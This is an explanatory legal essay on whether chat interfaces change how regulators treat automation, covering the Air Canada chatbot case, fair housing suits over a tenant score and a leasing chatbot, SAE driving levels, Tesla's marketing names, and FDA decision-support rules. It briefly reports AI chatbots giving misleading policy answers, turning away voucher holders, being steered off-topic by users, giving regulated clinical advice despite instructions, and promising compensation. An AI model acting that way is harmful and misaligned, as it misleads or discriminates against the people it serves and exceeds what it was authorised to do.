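# Does a Conversational Interface Change How Regulators Treat Similar Automation?

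## What it means for a rule to depend on an interface

Two automated systems can do much the same work even though one shows users a score or a button and the other answers questions in ordinary sentences. Lawmakers and regulators have written rules that cover both kinds, and it is often hard to tell whether the conversational interface itself makes any legal difference. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a simple version of this problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer while a page on the same website gave the right one.

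Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the support chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the two sides could not reach a settlement.

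Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." The chatbot had an interactive component but was "still just a part of Air Canada's website," and Rivers saw no difference between a wrong answer from a chatbot and one on a static page. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages,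 $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

The ruling carries limited weight because this tribunal's decisions may persuade later courts but set no precedent, as Deneys' *Company is liable for chatbot miscommunications, holds Canadian tribunal* notes. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. This gap matters little to the tribunal's reasoning, which depended on whose website carried the statement. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) emphasizes that the airline was liable even though the chatbot took no action on anyone's behalf and "only spoke."

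### The basic terms

A conversational interface lets people use a system by exchanging messages or speech in ordinary language. Humanlike presentation means features that make a system seem like a person, such as a name, a voice, first-person speech or expressed feelings. The two often occur together, but a system can have either without the other. A bank's chat window can answer in short phrases and have no name, and a car can greet its driver in a warm recorded voice but accept input only through a few buttons.

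Autonomy is how far a system decides or acts without a person approving or supervising each step. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the word in much the same way. Its explanatory *Recital 12* refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement." Stakes are how much harm follows if the system is wrong. The nearest term in the Act is risk, which *Article 3* defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

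Intended use is the purpose a maker gives a system, as shown by its design, labels and marketing. The US regulation on medical device labeling, in the eCFR's *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses*, equates it with the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labeling. Officials can infer that intent from what the firm says, how the article is designed or composed, or the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. The AI Act's version, "intended purpose," is based on the provider's instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. Two physically identical objects can be regulated differently because their purposes differ. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of how European law applies to a chatbot for stroke survivors, gives the example of a flat wooden stick, which is a food accessory when sold for popsicles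 but a medical device when sold for holding down the tongue during an examination of the mouth.

A rule's trigger is the fact about a system that makes the rule apply, and its duty is what somebody then has to do. In *Moffatt*, neither the trigger nor the duty referred to an interface. The trigger was a business's statement to its customer, and the duty was to take reasonable care that the statement was accurate.

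An interface can make a rule harder to comply with even when it doesn't affect whether the rule applies. European medical device law applies to software with a medical purpose, whatever technology produces its answers. The maker must then demonstrate safety and performance, and Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that the technology greatly affects this step. The maker of a scripted chatbot can review and clinically validate every reply in advance, but this is impossible with a generative language model, which composes its replies as it goes. Conversely, a rule that applies only to conversational systems may require very little, perhaps one line telling users that they are dealing with a machine.

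### The matched-pair test

One can test whether a rule depends on an interface by comparing a matched pair, meaning two systems that are alike in function, user, autonomy and stakes and differ only in interface. If the rule covers only one of them, its trigger depends on the interface. If it covers both but requires more of one, the duty it imposes depends on the interface.

Suppose a landlord can use a model to screen rental applicants in two ways. In one version, the landlord enters an applicant's details and gets a score. In the other, the landlord types a question about the same applicant, and an assistant using the same model and data gives the same assessment in a sentence or two. In both versions, the landlord makes the final decision, and an applicant could be denied a home because of a wrong assessment. Any difference in legal treatment therefore comes from the interface. This comparison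 has practical relevance in Colorado, which has two 2026 laws, one on decisions and one on conversation. The same method works for the other candidate triggers. For example, if the system still produces a score but rejects applicants without asking the landlord, any change in the legal result comes from autonomy.

The matched-pair test compares two products under one rule. It resembles fair housing testing, which, according to Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, typically compares interactions to find out whether people receive different information or treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as race.

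A dispute over SafeRent Solutions, which sold landlords a score for screening tenants, is close to the rental example but not identical. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher (a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent), lost an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021 after a SafeRent screening. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) reports that she offered references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time, and that the management company replied that it could not override the result. SafeRent argued that it was not liable for discrimination because landlords made the final decision. In July 2023 a federal judge let the claims under the Fair Housing Act go forward. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, the court found it enough at that stage for the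 plaintiffs to have alleged that landlords relied solely on the score and that the scores had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters. SafeRent settled for $2.275 million and admitted no fault.

The other dispute concerned a chatbot. In September 2023 Open Communities, a housing group near Chicago, sued the property manager Harbor Group and its software supplier, PERQ, under the same federal act. According to the group's *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), the complaint described conversational AI "posing as a leasing assistant" that detected voucher holders and told them of a blanket ban. The group had investigated such messages at more than 100 properties (Open Communities, 2024). Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* reported that the defendants settled in January 2024 without admitting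 wrongdoing, and that PERQ promised not to supply bots whose responses break the act by automatically denying housing to voucher holders.

Plaintiffs used the same statute against a score and a chatbot, and in both cases the core complaint was the effect on Black renters. The phrase about posing as a leasing assistant describes humanlike presentation, but the alleged wrong was the ban. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two systems also differed in user, function and autonomy. SafeRent's customer was the landlord, while Harbor's chatbot dealt with renters directly and, according to the plaintiffs, turned them away before they could apply, with no person in between. Both cases also settled, so no court decided whether either company had broken the law.

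### Four ways an interface can matter

An interface can matter legally because it directly triggers a rule, is evidence of the system's intended use, leads people to rely on the system more, or changes what the system does.

A rule most plainly depends on an interface when it names it. The AI Act imposes transparency duties on systems intended to interact with people, including chatbots. According to the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the reason is that such systems carry a risk of impersonation or deceit. Such a rule deliberately treats the rental pair differently, requiring a notice for the assistant but probably not for a number in a report.

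Often, though, a rule applies because of the maker's purpose, and the interface only helps to prove that purpose. The US regulation counts design as evidence of intent, and a chat window that opens by asking about symptoms is part of a product's design. Marsfeldt and colleagues conclude that European regulators look mainly at what a chatbot is for, and that friendliness or personality generally does not settle whether it is a medical device. A product sold as an "AI doctor" may count as educational if it gives only general information, while one with a modest name may take on a clinical role if it supports medical decisions. Tone matters when it signals clinical authority. Marsfeldt and colleagues also cite a count of 1,055 customized health chatbots, 59% of which presented themselves as medical experts, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Nurse" in the name or description. As of September 2024,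 none had approval from European, US or Australian device regulators, so a professional title, though evidence of purpose, evidently does not prompt regulators to act by itself.

An interface can affect how much harm a system causes by changing how much users rely on it. Suppose a screening model misjudges 4 applicants in every 100. If landlords follow half of its assessments when they see a score, 2 applicants in 100 are harmed. If they follow three quarters when an assistant explains the assessment in fluent sentences, 3 are harmed. The model's error rate is the same, but the greater harm gives a legislator who cares about the probability of harm a reason to treat the two versions differently. Whether people do rely more on humanlike systems is an empirical question. In a claim like Moffatt's, the claimant also has to prove reliance, so a persuasive interface could in principle help the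 claimant. Rivers found it reasonable to trust the chatbot without that argument, because nothing marked one part of the website as less reliable than another.

The last possibility, a change in function, causes the most trouble for the matched-pair test. A scoring form accepts fixed fields and returns one kind of output, while a chat box accepts whatever the user types. The landlord who has asked about an applicant's payment history can then ask which of five applicants would complain least, how to word a refusal, or whether a voucher is a good enough reason to refuse. A general language model will often answer these questions, even though nobody designed the product for them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes the same distinction between systems built for one defined task and systems that take unstructured input and serve many uses, each with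 its own risks.

People keep using corporate chatbots in ways the companies did not intend. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that the startup Sierra apologized to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got Gap's shopping chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. People also used the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot in ways the company did not want. A lawyer quoted in Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* did not consider this hacking and compared it to taking too many free cheese samples.

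Instructing a language model to stay within a regulator's limits does not reliably keep it there. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, told two popular language models to follow the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines, but the models still readily gave the sort of clinical advice that the agency regulates as a device. Those models are old now, so the result shows that this failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it happens today.

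Unlike a scoring form, a chatbot can produce what looks like a legal act, such as a promise to pay compensation. In a Chinese case, a user named Liang caught an AI system inventing a university campus. The system promised compensation if it was wrong and invited him to sue, which he did. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the judgment is now final according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. Sixth Tone reported the court's reasoning that the AI could not make binding statements of its own and that the developer had not authorized it to make them on the company's behalf.

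Unplanned uses can also affect what the law treats as a product's purpose. Under the US regulation, a firm's knowledge that people use its product for something it neither labels nor advertises can help show intent. For a device that already has clearance or approval, however, knowing that health care providers use it in a new way is not enough by itself. The AI Act has a separate category, "reasonably foreseeable misuse," for uses outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behavior. Free text makes many such uses foreseeable. Marsfeldt and colleagues imagine a user who types that they are 35, have had a stroke, and want to know if that is normal. The developer is then processing health data, even if it did not intend to, and if the chatbot uses the disclosure to shape its reply, it moves closer to being a medical device.

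True matched pairs are rare because adding a chat box to the screening model usually widens its function as well as changing its interface. When a regulator treats the two products differently, either change could be the reason. Even on the narrow task, the match is loose, because a generative assistant may give two people different answers to similar questions depending on how they phrase them. A maker could restore the match by scripting the assistant to accept only questions about the score and give only prepared replies, but the result would be close to a form in a chat window, without the flexibility that makes companies want a language model. The strict pair is therefore mostly useful for testing a rule's wording, by asking whether the text would still apply if the assistant could only report the score.

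## Driving automation: levels, duties and product names

Engineers have a shared vocabulary for how much of the driving a machine does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE is an association of engineers and its standard is voluntary, but one of the standard's stated purposes is to help lawmakers decide which systems a rule should cover. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind the standard called it a sort of "Constitution" for definitions in the field.

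### How SAE divides up the work of driving

SAE divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by what route. Tactical effort covers maneuvers such as overtaking or changing lanes, and operational effort covers split-second corrections to steering and braking. The "dynamic driving task" includes only the tactical and operational effort, so a navigation system that picks the route performs none of it.

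Within this task, SAE separates controlling the car's motion from watching the road and responding to what happens there. A system may hold its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead but fail to recognize some hazards, in which case a person has to keep watching for them.

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. It can be very narrow. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, introduced in March 2024, let drivers turn to other activities on motorways with physically separated lanes at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. BMWBLOG adds that it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. It did work in the dark, which BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* advertised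 as an advantage over rivals.

The last concept is the fallback, the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave its design domain. A person or the system must then either keep driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition," a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. If the system relies on a person to do this, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over.

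The levels follow from who does each of these jobs while the feature is switched on.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
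| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, is Level 1 on this scale. Ordinary cruise control is not on the scale because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. Automatic emergency braking is also excluded because it brakes only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

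The person's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the person is still the driver, even with both hands off the wheel, and has to supervise the system throughout. At Level 3 the person may stop supervising but must stay awake, because the system depends on them to take over on request or after an obvious failure such as a burst tire. At Level 4 the person is a passenger. If the passenger is asleep when a Level 4 motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

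A level describes a feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. It might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and the driver could use all of them on one trip.

### Design intent, not measured skill

In the standard's words, levels are "assigned, rather than measured." The manufacturer decides what a feature will do and what it will leave to the person, and the level reflects that decision. Poor performance by the feature or the person does not change the level. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle does not drop to Level 4, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even though a test driver supervises it.

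SAE's reason is that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level. Suppose an observer rides 1,000 kilometers in each of two cars, one at Level 2 and one at Level 4, and neither car makes a mistake. The observer could not tell from the driving which was which. The cars differ in what their makers have arranged to happen if something fails, and the observer could learn that only from the makers' design and instructions.

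A higher SAE level doesn't mean a more sophisticated machine. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been at Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep almost everything unexpected out of their way. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather must handle much harder conditions. SAE therefore treats the numbers as names for different ways of dividing driving duties between the person and the system, and rejects fractional levels such as 2.5. Carmakers and journalists use in-between labels anyway. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) calls the new Mercedes system "Level 2++," which is not a level in the standard.

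The 2021 edition of SAE J3016 is still in use. Its technically equivalent international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), remains the published edition, but in August 2023 ISO/SAE began a project to revise it. In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) review the standard's first ten years and find that it began as a common technical vocabulary and gradually expanded to cover the human roles around the machine, including remote assistance and fleet operation.

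### Two systems on the same motorway

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, and the Level 2 Motorway Assistant that replaces it make a good pair for testing autonomy as a regulatory trigger. EVMagz says the Motorway Assistant allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h as long as the driver stays attentive. It can also change lanes once the driver confirms with a glance. BMW dropped the Level 3 option from the 7 Series in its 2026 update, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, so the comparison is between a system on sale now and one that remains only in cars already sold.

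In dense traffic on a dry motorway at 50 km/h, the Level 2 and Level 3 systems look much alike, since both steer, brake and accelerate while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The Level 2 driver must watch the road, while the Level 3 driver can look at something else but has to respond to the car's prompts. Only the Level 2 system works at 120 km/h, so the lower-level system is more capable over most of the motorway's speed range.

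Mercedes made the same change. Its Level 3 Drive Pilot won German approval in late 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. According to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, explained the change by saying that being first with a technology does not mean it meets customers' needs. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles intersections, turns and traffic lights as well as motorways. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that it reaches drivers in selected California cities in December 2026 through an early access program.

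凤凰网 also reports that Mercedes was responsible for crashes that happened while Drive Pilot was driving, whereas drivers remain responsible when they use the new Level 2 system. Liability is set by legislatures, courts and the makers' own promises, not by J3016. SAE describes the roles in J3016 as technical rather than legal and warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" can have other meanings in law.

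Approval rules also separate Level 2 from Level 3. Many countries outside the United States approve vehicle types under shared United Nations regulations. A Level 2 system like BMW's falls under the rules for driver control assistance systems, or DCAS (UN Regulation 171), which focus on keeping the driver engaged. BMW has obtained this certification, which according to electrive lets it offer the system in 60 countries. A Level 3 motorway system falls under the rules for automated lane keeping (UN Regulation 157), which require the system to manage the driving itself, prompt the driver to take over in good time, and stop the car safely if the driver does not respond. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the UN process also produced the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, the usual term for Levels 3 to 5, in June 2026.

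In the United States, the level affects which crashes a company has to report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires reports from the manufacturers and operators named in its 2021 Standing General Order and uses them to look for safety defects. The order covers both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarizes the main test, which is that the system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash was serious, for example because someone died or went to the hospital or an airbag deployed. Companies have five days to report such crashes. For vehicles with automated driving systems, NHTSA also wants monthly reports of other crashes.

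The extra duty makes it misleading to compare the two levels by number of reports. Suppose a Level 2 system and a Level 3 system are each involved in ten crashes, of which two set off an airbag and eight only dent a bumper. If all eight dents meet the order's other conditions, the Level 3 company files ten reports and the Level 2 company files two. Anyone who compared the raw totals would think the Level 3 system was five times as dangerous.

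### Adding a voice

The two BMW systems differ in autonomy. Adding a voice assistant with a name and a friendly manner to the Level 2 Motorway Assistant would change only the interface. The driver could ask for a lane change aloud, and the car could explain why it is slowing down. The system would stay at Level 2 because the driver would still watch the road and supply the fallback. None of SAE's five criteria concerns how the person and the car communicate. The crash reporting duty would not change either, since it depends on which type of automation was engaged.

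Even a far more capable assistant would not by itself change a car's automation level. Planning the trip, booking a parking space and choosing the departure time are strategic work, which SAE leaves out of the driving task. The level would change only if the maker also took over the job of watching the road.

An interface can still affect safety within a level. A Level 3 request to intervene is useful only if the person notices it, and a Level 2 system is safe only if the driver keeps supervising. A friendly voice could weaken that supervision. In one driving-simulator study, people trusted an automated car more when it had a name and a voice. Regulators can respond by requiring driver monitoring and warnings, as the UN rules for Level 2 systems do, without reclassifying the car because of its voice.

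### Can a maker choose its own duties?

SAE holds that the manufacturer determines a system's level and that no test can conclusively verify it. Where the law attaches duties to the level, the manufacturer therefore seems able to choose its own duties. A company could build a system that drives almost everywhere, tell customers to keep watching, and call it Level 2. The driver would then remain responsible, minor crashes would need no monthly report, and the company would avoid the approval rules for automated driving. Proposals to grade AI agents using driving levels have the same problem.

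NHTSA acknowledges that under earlier versions of its order, companies misreported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. Because the mistakes went in both directions, they are weak evidence that companies deliberately understate their systems' levels. But they show that a regulator relying on self-classification can end up with unreliable data.

A low automation level does not imply low stakes either. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that cars using openpilot, a driver-assistance system, crashed into stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring 11. Supervised systems can kill when supervision fails, and a company does not remove that danger by leaving supervision to the driver.

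SAE defends J3016 as a vocabulary that imposes no requirements on systems and does not rate their safety. If a legislature gives Level 2 systems too few duties, it can add more without redefining Level 2. For example, NHTSA can investigate a suspected safety defect at any level, as in the openpilot investigation.

Defining levels by design intent rather than measured behavior also has a practical advantage, because people in the car need to know their job before anything goes wrong. If a level depended on how well the system or the person performed, a Level 3 user who fell asleep might change the car's level just when it needed a driver. Fixing the roles in advance lets the manual, training and warnings all describe the same arrangement. The maker is the obvious party to fix them because it knows how it designed and tested the feature.

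The choice also constrains the maker. A company that picks Level 2 cannot honestly sell its customers the freedom to read or watch a film, which was the main attraction of Level 3. To offer that freedom at Level 3, it has to build a system that detects when it is reaching its limits and warns the driver in time.

This defense works for the vocabulary but only partly for laws that use it. Where a duty depends entirely on the label, a maker has some freedom to choose the lighter duty, so regulators need a separate check on performance. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking that would ask for public comment on how to test the competence of automated driving systems. Such tests would check whether a system deserves its high level, but would do little about a highly capable system that its maker calls Level 2. In that case, a regulator can compare the design intent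 in the maker's classification with the intent in its advertising.

### Tesla's product names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made that comparison in its case against Tesla. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," and described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." In SAE's terms, this describes Level 4 or 5, where the system also handles the fallback. But Tesla's cars needed a supervising driver. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), they could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared or at the time of the decision.

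The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licenses in November 2023. Tesla then replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept the name "Autopilot." An administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on November 20. The judge found that Tesla's use of both original names was misleading and violated state law, and proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days.

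On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturer license, so the company could keep building cars in the state. It also gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on February 17, 2026, that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and that neither license would be suspended. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reported that sales continued without interruption.

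The settlement of the naming dispute comes close to a matched pair, in which autonomy and stakes are equal and only presentation differs. The DMV required a change of wording and did not make its decision conditional on any change to the driving software. A new name could therefore make unlawful marketing lawful, even though the car had the same sensors, software and need for supervision.

The relevant claim was about what the car could do. "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" suggest that nobody needs to watch the road, but neither name makes a car seem like a person. In April 2021, a month before the advertising in the DMV's case began, SAE had discouraged the term "self-driving" because people use it for at least three situations: no driver is present, no person is performing the driving task, or a system is performing any part of it. A Level 2 car is self-driving in the last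 sense, but a buyer who understands the word in one of the other senses may look away from the road. Adding "(Supervised)" is meant to rule those senses out.

### Laws on marketing automated vehicles

California also has a statute on partial automation, Vehicle Code section 24011.5, in force since January 2023. It requires manufacturers and dealers to give buyers a separate notice that names any Level 2 feature and explains its functions and limits. It also forbids names or marketing that would lead a reasonable person to believe that such a feature makes the car autonomous. The statute takes its category from J3016, so the standard's definitions have legal effect here even though SAE imposes no duties. A manufacturer that chooses Level 2 becomes subject to the naming rule. This partly answers the objection that manufacturers can choose their own duties, because a company that leaves supervision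 to the driver must also say so in its advertising.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces the maker's freedom further by having the government decide whether a vehicle passes a legal test for self-driving and then authorize it. The Act also creates two marketing offenses. One covers using protected terms, which ministers set by regulation, for unauthorized vehicles. The other covers promotional communications likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can safely and legally drive itself, whatever words the company uses. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to protect, and it then aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

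China acted through instructions to the industry. In April 2025, a few weeks after a crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 killed three people, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in carmakers and told them not to exaggerate their driver-assistance systems' abilities and to explain the limits clearly. In August 2025, the ministry and the national market regulator published a draft notice that would bar companies from using names or advertising implying that a driver-assistance system is autonomous. The April instruction could take effect faster than a statute, but it defined the prohibited language less precisely than a list of protected terms would.

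All three governments regulate how a car is presented because the presentation could falsely suggest to drivers that the car needs no supervision. A humanlike manner matters to them only so far as it encourages that mistake. A supervised car could have a human name, tell jokes and speak in the first person without breaking these rules, while a silent car could break them if its impersonal product name suggested that it drives itself.

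A voice assistant that tells the driver to relax because it has everything under control is a harder case. That statement would be an ordinary claim about autonomy in an advertisement. It could mislead the driver just as badly when spoken in the car after the sale, but rules written for product names and promotional material may not cover it there. If they don't, a regulator would have to treat the statement as a safety problem in the car's design.

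## Medical software under the US Food and Drug Administration

Whether US law treats software as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, much as a driving system's SAE level depends on what the carmaker designs it to do. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, preventing, curing or mitigating a disease or other condition. If the software is a device, the maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

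Software that performs the same analysis can therefore be a device in one product but not in another. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an FDA guidance document for industry, gives the example of software that analyzes retinal images. It is not a device when used to control access to a building, but it would be if it looked for eye disease in the same images.

Using AI does not by itself make a product a device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, quotes the agency's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." The FDA also applies its definition of a device to each software function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions.

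### The exemption for clinical decision support

Much hospital software helps professionals decide what to do for a patient, for instance by flagging a risky prescription or listing the treatments that fit a diagnosis. The usual name for it is clinical decision support. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some of this software out of the device definition. A function qualifies only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

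1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
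4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern data. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyzes them remains a device. Exempt software can use a radiologist's written findings but cannot examine the scan.

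The third criterion allows recommendations that inform a professional's judgment but not outputs that replace or direct it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA took this to mean that software had to offer more than one option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of that guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought some of its conditions had no basis in the statute.

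The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. Software can now give a professional a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, it can recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* points out that such software is still technically a regulated product. The FDA has said only that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, and it could withdraw that policy without a change in the statute.

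The new policy does not cover urgent decisions. It covers software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the FDA would still regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, the policy covers software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury.

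The fourth criterion requires that a professional be able to check the reasoning. The FDA recommends that makers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show how its logic applies to the particular patient, including which data are missing. Makers can meet the criterion in other ways.

Two of the FDA's examples are nearly alike except on this criterion. One program ranks cancer drugs for a health professional, and the other ranks depression treatments for one. Both use a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer program also identifies the full study reports and the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is the only one of the two that counts as a device.

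This criterion reflects a concern about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or miss a problem the software did not flag. The FDA, citing a 2004 paper by M.L. Cummings, considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, when people have little time to weigh other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion even if its explanations are good, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review them.

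The secretary of health and human services can also return an exempt function to device regulation, after notice and public comment, if the secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Why patients are outside the exemption

The exemption covers recommendations to health care professionals, meaning people licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care. This includes nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers, but not patients or family caregivers. Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the device definition even if the same recommendations would be exempt when given to a doctor.

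The requirement for independent review suggests why Congress drew the line there. A doctor who learns that a recommendation comes from a certain guideline can compare the guideline with the patient's history, but many patients couldn't judge whether the same explanation was right. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has since linked the independent-review criterion to whether users know enough medicine to evaluate an output.

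A license is only a rough sign of that knowledge. Someone who has managed their own diabetes for 30 years may be better at checking advice about insulin than a newly licensed physical therapist, yet only the therapist counts as a professional. But a maker can verify a license before giving someone access, while it cannot easily find out what each patient knows.

As a matter of policy, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software, even when it qualifies as a device. On January 6, 2026, the agency also revised its policy on general wellness products. According to the National Law Review, it will not focus its oversight on products that measure things like blood glucose, blood pressure and oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria. Using generative AI does not necessarily bring a product under review either. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom gave its over-the-counter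 glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes personalized wellness recommendations, and it told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the feature did not require a premarket submission.

### The same tool as a panel and as a chat

The FDA's decision-support guidance contains no chatbot examples, but one can apply its criteria to the same tool with and without a chat interface. Suppose a hospital's software reads a patient's medication list and warns that two of the drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. In the panel version, the warning appears in a box in the patient's record, with a link to the drugs' approved labeling. In the chat version, a doctor asks whether the drugs are safe together and gets the same warning and link in a sentence.

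Neither version is a device. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings for professionals among its examples of exempt software, as long as the professional can check the basis for the warning, and none of the four criteria refers to the form of the output. If the maker removes the link and all other information about the warning's basis, both versions become devices. They also become devices if the maker keeps the link but offers the tool to patients and it advises them not to combine the drugs.

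A sepsis alert is a device even without a conversational interface. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis from patient information and alerts a professional, because the software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Both reasons still apply if a chat message replaces the alarm, or if the chat reports possible sepsis only when a doctor asks. The policy on single recommendations does not cover this software, because the urgency of the decision means that it fails the fourth criterion. A version for patients recovering at home would also be a device, for the additional reason that its users are not professionals.

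| Tool | User | As a panel | As a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction warning, basis shown | Professional | Not a device | Not a device |
| Drug-interaction warning, basis hidden | Professional | Device | Device |
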